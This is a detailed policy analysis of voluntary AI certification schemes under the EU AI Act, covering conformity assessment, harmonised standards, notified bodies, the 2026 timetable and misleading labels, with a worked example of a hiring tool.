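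The final law differs from the draft in ways that could change some scores. For example, the Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be free of errors and complete, which probably no large dataset is. The final Article 10 requires this only "to the best extent possible". But the seven subjects stayed the same, so a scheme that did not cover logging in 2023 would still have a gap under Article 12.

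### What the schemes cover and the Act leaves out

Environmental and social well-being is the clearest case. According to Adra-e, VDE's label covered environmental impact, a right to repair and resource-saving infrastructure. Malta's certificate and the EU's pilot also had criteria for environmentally friendly AI. Several schemes covered effects on society. The Certificate of Fairness focused on the workplace, and Z-Inspection, an audit process for trustworthy AI, covered democratic values and the concentration of power.

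The Act requires none of this for high-risk systems. A provider can comply with Articles 9 to 15 however much electricity it uses, and without considering how many recruiters its hiring tool will put out of work. The Act only encourages companies to follow voluntary codes on subjects like sustainability. European standards bodies are preparing a standard for evaluating AI's environmental impact, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. That should make figures from different companies easier to compare, but companies that measure their energy use don't have to reduce it as a result.

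These extra criteria can make a certificate harder to use as legal evidence. VDE counts renewable electricity towards its fairness grade, so an authority checking for discrimination would have to ignore the overall grade and ask for the answers it is based on.

Some schemes also cover ordinary reliability. The Swiss label, for example, has criteria for handling outages and updating a service without trouble. Customers care about reliability whether or not a service is risky. The Act mostly leaves privacy, another common criterion, to data-protection law.

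### From classification to the CE mark

A provider first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. The Act lists eight areas of use, including employment, for which the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Systems in these areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify for this exception, but software that ranks applicants wouldn't. A provider that uses the exception still has to document its reasons and register the system. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

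AI is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws. Many medical devices are in this group.

The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the requirements. In some cases a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, has to carry it out.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
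|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and the other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products | Whoever the law on that product says, usually a notified body |
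| Vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Nobody under the AI Act itself; the laws on these products are to include similar requirements |

For the vendor of a hiring tool, Articles 43 to 49 work out like this:

1. The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It goes through the technical file to see whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15.
3. It checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file.
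4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it has to keep for ten years.
5. It adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software.
6. It registers itself and the tool in an EU database, and can then start selling.

A vendor that substantially modifies its system must repeat the conformity assessment. Changes that the vendor planned and documented during the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a vendor that retrains its model every month should describe the retraining in the original technical documentation.

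For a biometric system, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the training data and runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If no other check can settle whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the model. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and it audits the provider regularly during that time.

The rules for products leave more gaps. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures in each product law and found that dangerous AI can fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Under these rules, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessor, whatever the AI does. Their example is custom-made medical software whose mistakes could kill a patient. Most custom-made devices need no outside assessment, so these rules don't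 subject the software to the Act's high-risk duties.

Jacobs and the other researchers also found that many product procedures include no audit of the company's quality management system. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, seems to fix much of this problem by adding an assessment of that system and later surveillance, but it does not address custom-made software. The researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets assessors and so has a stake in outside assessment, but anyone can check their main points against the laws they cite.

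### Mostly self-assessment

Providers in seven of the eight listed areas always assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can avoid a notified body by fully applying the standards, once they exist. The 2026 amendment confirms that product manufacturers can also keep using a procedure without an outside assessor if the product's own law allows this and they follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

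*EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an online guide to the procedure, stresses that a company can't produce the necessary evidence during the assessment, and calls the assessment "the point at which you find out whether you did the work". That is a fair description for an honest company, but a dishonest or careless one can pass itself, because nobody else has to look at the result before the tool reaches its first customer.

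Several private schemes go further than the law on outside assessment. Malta's certificate required an accredited auditor, TÜV AUSTRIA inspects the system itself, and Fraunhofer planned to use accredited inspectors. A vendor of hiring systems can't get this kind of scrutiny through the Act. Article 43 prescribes self-assessment for employment systems, and the amendment's list of codes for designating notified bodies covers biometrics and regulated products but not hiring.

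Unlike the private schemes, the law gives authorities the power to punish providers. They can demand the technical file, order a provider to fix or withdraw its product, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the lower limit applies, and the amendment extends this to somewhat larger companies.

Whether the threat works depends on how often authorities inspect vendors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could save €60,000 by skipping proper bias tests. The largest possible fine is €300,000. If the fine were the only risk, skipping the tests would save money on average unless the chance of the maximum fine was above one in five. Losing the right to sell the tool could easily cost the vendor more than the fine, so the real deterrent is stronger. But a one-in-five chance of inspection seems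 optimistic for a small vendor of office software, at least in the first few years.

If the same company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for supervising the tool. When a start-up builds on another company's model, its national authority normally supervises it.

### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

Articles 9 to 15 use broad terms such as "appropriate", and harmonised standards are meant to give companies more precise specifications. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

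Once a harmonised standard is published in the Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it complies unless they can show that it doesn't. A finished standard gives no such protection until it is published, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre made clear in 2024. The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers. Nobody has to use a harmonised standard, but a company that doesn't must show by other means that its approach is good enough.

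The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the organisations that wrote the standard, says it applies to AI providers in any sector and is part of a larger set. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

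EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which ISO/IEC 42001 can't do because it isn't a harmonised standard. The extent of that presumption is in some doubt, because the European Commission's request for standards described it as covering only Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment uses broader wording that includes quality management, the subject of Article 17. A company relying on EN 18286 should read the decision that listed it in the Official Journal, not just the standard's title.

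EN 18286 covers quality management, which is only part of what the AI Act requires. The standards for the other subjects were all still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. A vendor could therefore follow EN 18286 and still have no official guidance on how to measure bias in its hiring tool.

| Subject | Related article | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
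| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Managing bias | 10 | prEN 18283 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The draft on bias matters most for hiring software. If it recommends a metric, vendors and private assessors would finally have a common starting point. It is much less likely to set a single acceptable limit on bias for every use of AI, since a gap that is tolerable in a music service could be indefensible in recruitment.

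Private schemes may have some influence on these standards. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) identified parts of IEEE's standards and certification criteria that could meet needs arising from the draft Act, and recommended ways to adopt or develop them. The consortium behind VDE's label had similar hopes for its own standard. If the final standards include material from either scheme, companies already using that scheme will have less to change.

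EN 18286 took legal effect 94 days after adoption. At the same speed, the other standards would have to be adopted by the end of August 2027 to take legal effect when the duties for listed uses begin, and companies would then have no time to implement them. Late standards would mean more legal uncertainty for a hiring vendor. A biometrics company would have a bigger problem, because it must go to a notified body if there are no standards or Commission specifications.

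### Will there be enough notified bodies?

In May 2026, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in its statement *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and then assess all the medical AI that needed it. The association's members have a commercial interest in smooth designation, but they also know from the medical-device rules how slow it can be. Nobody seems to have published a count of designations since.

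The amendment is meant to prevent a bottleneck. Assessors can apply once and be examined once for both the AI Act and the relevant product law, if the product law has a procedure for this. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also begin assessing the AI in them before being designated under the AI Act. They can do this only if their existing notification shows that they meet some of the Act's conditions, including independence and technical competence.

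This stopgap seems to end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. These bodies have to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, and according to the amendment's introduction, their temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If so, a manufacturer could get its assessment done early, but one that waited until spring 2028 would need a body with a full designation. The article itself only sets the deadline for applying, however, so a body with a pending application might be able to continue doing assessments. The Commission would do well to settle this soon.

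All this matters for surgical robots and face recognition, but hardly at all for recruitment software, which doesn't need a notified body.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act's requirements were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in products from August 2027. The European Union postponed both dates because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

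| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for hiring and the other listed uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
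| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities have to comply |

The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU changes the law a second time.

Systems first sold before 2 December 2027 don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without complying, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to comply from its first sale. This gives companies a reason to launch early, and a buyer comparing the two products in 2029 might not realise that only one had been through a conformity assessment. The advantage may not last long, because a vendor that never makes a significant change will soon have an outdated product.

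Tools intended for public authorities must meet the high-risk requirements by August 2030, even if they never change. A city council could therefore spend more than two years using hiring software that doesn't meet them.

### A certified recruitment tool under the Act

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells the CV-screening tool from the earlier examples. The tool has passed a private assessment based on Fraunhofer's catalogue, with a two-point gap between qualified men and qualified women, where the limit was five. The company plans to launch it in the EU in January 2028, so it has to comply with the Act from the first sale.

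It can't present the certificate and skip the conformity assessment, but it can put much of the private audit file to use.

| Evidence from the private assessment | Where it helps | What the company still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Article 9 | Any missing risks to fundamental rights; a process for updating the analysis |
| Description of the data and bias tests | Article 10 | Proof that the data suit the applicants and countries the tool is for |
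| System description and test reports | Article 11 | Everything else on the Act's list of contents for the technical file |
| Measures that let recruiters intervene | Article 14 | A check that recruiters can really overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy and robustness tests | Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy figures in the instructions; security tests if the audit had none |
| Monthly check of the gap | Articles 9 and 17 | A full plan for monitoring the tool and reporting serious incidents |

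The system might lack automatic logging, since a private assessor may not have asked for it. The provider always has to add the declaration, the CE mark and the registration, because private certification doesn't supply them. The private evidence also has to describe the version on sale.

The 2021 cost study for the Commission gives a rough idea of the possible saving. It allowed 343 hours for meeting the requirements, including 202 for data, documentation, and robustness and accuracy. If the private assessment had produced all the evidence on those subjects, the company would already have done about 59% of the work. In practice the share will be lower, because someone has to rearrange the material and fill the gaps. Setting up a quality management system is additional work.

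The amendment makes that part easier for small companies. Previously, only microenterprises (fewer than ten employees) could meet some of the quality-management requirements in a simplified way. The ten-person firm in the earlier cost example would have been one employee too large. Now all small and medium-sized companies have this option, unless they have partner companies or belong to a group. They can also use a simplified form for the technical file. The savings will depend on guidelines the Commission has yet to write, and the amendment does not allow a lower level of protection.

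The company's evidence on ethnic bias is more awkward because the test requires data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Act allows a provider to use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. The provider must protect the data, keep other parties from seeing them and delete them afterwards.

That last condition could cause trouble for private certifiers. It seems to let the company show an outside assessor the results of its ethnic-bias test but not the data, so the assessor can't simply repeat the test. The assessor could watch the company run it, or build a separate set of CVs from volunteers who agree to this use, but either would probably make the audit more expensive. Tests for bias by gender or age don't raise the same problem, because EU law doesn't give data on gender or age the same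 special protection.

If the tool uses another company's language model, the Act requires the vendor and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the vendor can comply. Since the amendment, authorities can fine companies that break this rule. A private certifier can only ask for such information and mark the product down if the supplier refuses.

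The employer that buys the tool has duties too. It has to assign suitably trained people to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. Neither the vendor's private certificate nor its CE mark is evidence that the employer meets these duties.

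## What voluntary certificates can still do under the new rules

A private AI certificate can give buyers an independent opinion of a system that the AI Act lets the vendor assess alone. It can also cover the many systems on which the Act imposes few duties or none, and help a company prepare for the duties that start in December 2027. But it can't replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires, and it gives no presumption that a system complies with the Act. The main danger is that buyers will mistake it for official approval.

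### What the AI Act recognises

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption of compliance as "unique to harmonised standards". It also says that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't qualify because its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires.

"Unique" is a little too strong, because the European Commission's *Article 42* page sets out three other ways to satisfy part of the Act, two of which involve security.

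| What the vendor has | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A private AI certificate, such as TRUSTED AI or ISO/IEC 42001 | None, though the audit file may be useful evidence |
| A data-protection seal under the GDPR | None, though the audit file may be useful evidence |
| A system that follows a harmonised standard | Presumption for the requirements the standard covers |
| Training and test data that reflect where and how customers will use the system | Presumption for one of the requirements on data |
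| A certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme | Presumption for security, as far as the certificate covers it |
| A product that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act | Counts as meeting the security requirements |

A private certificate can still help indirectly. The presumption of conformity comes from following EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, but a certifier's audit report is decent evidence that a vendor follows it. Similarly, a vendor selling a hiring tool in Portugal could use a private test report to show that its data reflect Portuguese applicants. An authority could still disagree with either report.

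### Security and data-protection certificates

For security, the AI Act recognises only certificates from schemes under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and only once the EU has published the scheme's reference in its Official Journal. The widely held ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't count.

Even a recognised certificate may leave gaps. For a hiring tool, it could show that outsiders can't steal CVs but not that an applicant can't fool the ranking with hidden text, which the vendor would then have to prove separately. The requirements on accuracy and robustness also still apply to a tool with a security certificate, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

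The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products, may reduce demand for these certificates. Under the rule that the European Union copied into the AI Act in 2026, the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity serves as proof of compliance. A company that must write that declaration anyway has less reason to pay for a voluntary certificate on the same subject.

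Data protection is a useful comparison because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives voluntary certificates an official role. Article 42 has provided for them since May 2018. Public authorities approve the criteria, and a regulator setting a fine must consider any certificate the company holds. Certified companies remain fully responsible for obeying the law.

The first Europe-wide seal, Europrivacy, won approval only in October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR took effect. Europrivacy's own *Certification Schemes* presents it as suitable for every kind of data processing, including innovative technologies. A vendor of hiring software could use the seal to show that it handles applicants' data properly, but not that the software ranks applicants accurately or that recruiters can overrule it.

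It is much less clear how many companies have taken up GDPR certification. A reliable count would help show whether official recognition creates demand or whether companies ignore recognised certificates too. For now, the GDPR mainly shows that official recognition can take years.

### Has the law made the certificates redundant?

Few people seem to argue outright that EU law has made voluntary certificates unnecessary. The European Commission came close in 2021, when it rejected an official label even as an addition to binding rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise and answer a related objection, that law may be the more legitimate way to make AI trustworthy because it has more democratic authority and enforcement power than any voluntary scheme.

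There is also a good economic argument that voluntary certificates will be redundant. A certificate is useful when it distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. From December 2027, every newly launched hiring tool will need risk management, checks for bias and human oversight. If a certificate covered the same things, an employer would learn from it only that the vendor obeys the law, which the employer might have assumed anyway, and the vendor would have paid twice for similar work.

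This argument holds for most AI in medical devices, which a notified body has to examine, but it is weak for hiring software, which only the vendor has to check before sale. Careful and careless vendors can both add the CE mark, so an outside assessor who tests their tools on the same CVs could help an employer tell them apart.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue instead that certification can operate while slow-moving law catches up. The postponement of the high-risk duties supports their argument for now, but it will be much weaker for high-risk systems once those duties start. The lack of an outside check is a more lasting reason to keep the certificates.

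This role may also be temporary. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission can require notified bodies to assess hiring tools and the other listed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. If it imposed that requirement, most private certificates for hiring software would add much less.

### Hiring tools that escape the new duties

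Until December 2027, an employer can't rely on the high-risk rules to make a vendor check its tool. Anti-discrimination laws already apply, but they don't require the vendor to produce a technical file. A private assessment is one of the few ways to get an outside opinion before buying.

The need continues after that date because tools already on the market are exempt. According to the amendment's introduction, a vendor that lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without "the need for additional certification".

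Assessing these exempt tools is probably the best remaining use for a private certificate in recruitment. An employer could instead write the Act's requirements into the contract and ask for an outside test, which might work just as well as a certificate.

A certificate can also help a vendor prepare for the Act, if the vendor chooses the scheme carefully. Each harmonised standard listed by the EU has an annex that matches the legal requirements to the relevant clauses of the standard. A vendor can compare a private scheme's criteria with that annex before paying for an audit. If the scheme omits half of the requirements in the annex, the vendor would do better to spend the money on meeting the standard.

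CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, the first for customers around the world and the second to comply with EU law. That makes sense for a company whose international customers already ask for the ISO certificate. A small vendor selling only in Europe should probably start with the European standard and get the ISO certificate if it begins to lose contracts without it.

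### Systems outside the high-risk list

Most AI systems are not high-risk. When the European Commission prepared the AI Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements under it. For some others, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

Voluntary certificates can still cover the many systems outside the AI Act's high-risk list, but buyers have little reason to pay for an audit of most of them, such as a spam filter that costs a few euros a month. Certificates are more promising for systems that fall just outside the list but can still do harm. For example, the list includes software that prices life and health insurance but not software that prices car insurance. Car insurance software could charge people more because of where they live and so disadvantage an ethnic minority.

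The Act's main tool for such systems is the voluntary code of conduct. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, the text of the relevant provision, the Commission's AI Office and the member states have to encourage codes that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. They also have to help with codes for any AI system on subjects such as:

- the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI;
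- energy use and other environmental effects;
- training for people who develop or use AI;
- diverse development teams and the involvement of affected people;
- effects on vulnerable people, disabled people and gender equality.

Codes on these subjects are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators of progress, which could make them more precise than many of the private schemes. For instance, an insurers' code could set a maximum price difference between neighbourhoods with similar accident rates.

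Article 95 of the AI Act doesn't require an outside check on voluntary codes of conduct, and a single company can write a code for itself. A vendor that says it follows a code could therefore have met demanding targets set with consumer groups, or it could have written a page of promises. A certifier could make the codes more useful by checking whether companies meet them and publishing the results.

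The 2026 amendment also removes one obstacle to such checks. Companies whose AI is not high-risk can now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct serious bias, under the same conditions as companies with high-risk AI. A certificate for car-insurance software could therefore require a test for ethnic bias, although the certifier would probably have to rely on the vendor to run the test.

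### Is anyone using Germany's MISSION KI standard?

Germany has developed a voluntary standard aimed especially at start-ups and smaller companies whose AI systems fall below the high-risk threshold. It came out of MISSION KI, a federal project that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, the national academy of science and engineering. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the project's partners, including VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab, presented the standard and a digital testing portal in Berlin in November 2025.

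OECD's *MISSION KI* entry explains the procedure. For the car-insurance software, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company describes the software, its purpose and the setting in which insurers will use it.
2. It works out how much protection each subject needs. Non-discrimination would probably get a "high".
3. It grades the software from A to D, using documents and technical tests as evidence.
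4. It compares the grades with the protection needs. A subject with a high need has to get an A.
5. It writes a report, which applies only to that version of the software and that purpose.

This standard combines VDE's graded questions with the risk analysis in Fraunhofer's catalogue. It also fixes one of the worst problems with VDE's label, which is that clean electricity can make up for discrimination. Under the standard, each criterion has to reach its own minimum, and environmental sustainability isn't one of the six subjects. However, a pass means only that the company's measures look appropriate for the risks it identified, and the standard doesn't measure how much risk remains.

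The standard is also a self-assessment, with optional outside validation. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), VDE offers to prepare the analysis with the customer, guide it through each step and document the results jointly. That could be very helpful to a small company, but it is closer to consultancy than to an independent audit, so an insurer shown the report should ask who chose the grades.

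Companies can therefore use the standard now, but there is little sign that they do. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases, though this is weak evidence, as it was for VDE's label. The German research centre DFKI describes work linked to MISSION KI that tests assessment methods in five medical fields, from detecting skin cancer to forecasting demand for ambulances. These are research trials, so they do not show that companies are paying to use the standard, and a tool that diagnoses cancer may well be too risky for a standard meant for low-risk systems.

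The standard had been out for only about a year by late 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure. One advantage over Malta's scheme is that a company can download the open-source tool and try it without applying to anyone. But this will make the standard's use harder to count, because a company can complete the whole assessment without telling the project's partners.

### Rewarding companies that do more than the law requires

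The companies and researchers who favour voluntary certificates mostly present them as an addition to the law. Adra-e describes self-regulation as a complement to regulation. Benedikt Pulver of TÜV SÜD, which sells a mark for low-risk AI, likewise argues in a company press release that regulation alone can't create trust in AI. The mark can cover robots that plan their routes around a factory, and the tests include energy efficiency as well as safety.

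Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry that companies will do only what the law requires, because they gain nothing by doing more. Certificates could change that by showing buyers which products exceed the legal minimum. Their model is LEED, the American rating system for green buildings, which has four levels and gives partial credit, so a building doesn't have to excel at everything to earn a certificate.

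A similar rating for hiring tools could be useful. It might award a basic level to tools whose selection rates for qualified men and qualified women differ by no more than five percentage points, and a higher level to those that keep the difference below two. An employer could then see that one legal product is fairer than another, at least by that measure.

Most existing certificates can't reward better performance, because their owners never set common numerical measures. ISO/IEC 42001 covers processes, and two tools can pass under Fraunhofer's method with different limits. These certificates can still complement the law by adding an outside check or a subject such as energy use.

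*Self-Regulation under the EU AI Act*, a preprint on labels and certificates, lists further benefits for small companies, including customer trust, easier market entry and lower legal risk. The gain in customer trust is plausible, since labels raised it in most experiments. The audit may lower legal risk by leading a company to fix a problem before an authority finds it, but the certificate itself gives no protection.

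Governments could give private assessments a larger role. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that sets up a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against goals defined by the state. The AI Act also sets requirements for hiring software, but it leaves vendors to check their own compliance.

### AIA Cert and the risk of misleading buyers

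The European Centre for Certification and Privacy (ECCP), which manages Europrivacy, has designed a certificate called AIA Cert around the AI Act. In an announcement for the Act's second anniversary, Europrivacy presented it as a way to check compliance, find gaps and give customers evidence. AIA Cert covers the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the OECD's AI principles, and a company can combine it with the Europrivacy seal.

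A single audit covering several sets of rules could save work, especially for a company that already needs a data-protection audit. *Preparing for the AI Act* (Tassone, 2026) presents the scheme as a way for organisations to assess their AI governance against the Act and other principles. Tassone works for a consultancy, but her description of what such a certificate can do is sensible.

ECCP goes further on its *AIA Cert* page, where it offers to "assess and certify compliance with the major AI regulations". The OECD principles aren't a regulation, and the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty between states. ECCP also notes that every national authority in the EU recognises the Europrivacy seal, but that recognition comes from data-protection law and doesn't extend to AIA Cert.

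Buyers could easily mistake the certificate for an official one because its name sounds like "AI Act certificate", its text includes a promise of compliance, and its owner runs an official EU seal. In 2021, the European Commission had a similar concern that people might confuse a voluntary label with the CE mark.

Buyers are most likely to mistake a private certificate for an official one with products like hiring software, for which the law provides no official certificate. An employer who asks a vendor for "the AI Act certificate" may be shown a private one and have nothing official to compare it with. Until December 2027, that certificate would also cover high-risk duties that don't yet apply, and the certifier would have to interpret many of them without finished standards.

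This is a good reason to make certificates clearer, but not to ban them. Malta's Mark of Credit already states that it isn't a licence or regulatory approval, and AIA Cert could carry a similar sentence on its front page. The certificate should also name the software version and list the articles of the Act that the assessor checked. Once the duties apply, an employer can protect itself by asking the vendor for its EU declaration of conformity and looking up the tool in the EU database.

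How often buyers make this mistake is an open question. A researcher could measure this by showing a few hundred HR managers a private certificate and asking whether an authority had approved the product. If a third said yes, the scheme owners would have a serious problem.

### When an ethical-AI label counts as a sustainability label

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) also restricts what companies can promise on labels. It is mainly about misleading green claims, but it probably covers some labels for ethical AI too. It has applied since 27 September 2026, according to the EU Retail Platform's *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2026).

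The directive bans sustainability labels aimed at consumers unless a public authority created them or they are based on a proper certification scheme. Its definition of a sustainability label, which the trade site CosmeticOBS quotes, covers any voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its "environmental or social characteristics". The directive's introduction includes equal treatment, gender equality and respect for human rights among these social characteristics.

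A label that advertises an app as fair to women would therefore probably count, while one that covers only accuracy or security probably wouldn't. The European Commission notes in its guidance that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, so what follows is a best guess.

| Label | Probably covered? |
|---|---|
| A gender-equality label, such as GEEIS-AI, in adverts for a consumer app | Yes |
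| VDE's fairness grade on a smart speaker | Yes, because it includes working conditions and renewable energy |
| A label listing the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI | Yes, because they include fairness and environmental well-being |
| A label that covers only cybersecurity | No |
| Any of these on hiring software sold to employers | No, unless national law goes further |

According to the law firm Linklaters, the directive does not cover sales between businesses, although member states can extend the protection to them. This exclusion, shown in the last row of the table, greatly limits the directive's effect on AI certificates. Employers, hospitals and banks that buy AI systems would therefore have to rely on other rules against misleading advertising.

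For consumer products, the directive could change how the schemes work. A company can own the label it uses, but the scheme has to be open to all traders on fair terms, and someone independent of both the scheme owner and the company has to monitor compliance. A smart-speaker maker could no longer show VDE's fairness grade based only on its own declaration. If the D-seal's coverage of data ethics makes it a sustainability label, the Danish plan for one organisation to write the criteria and carry out the audits would also conflict with the independence requirement.

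The directive also bans sellers from presenting a feature as special when the law requires it of all products of the same kind. Once the AI Act's duties apply to toys with high-risk AI, a toymaker won't be able to advertise compliance with them as an advantage over its rivals. A label on the box would have to cover something beyond those duties, such as lower energy use or better results in an independent test.
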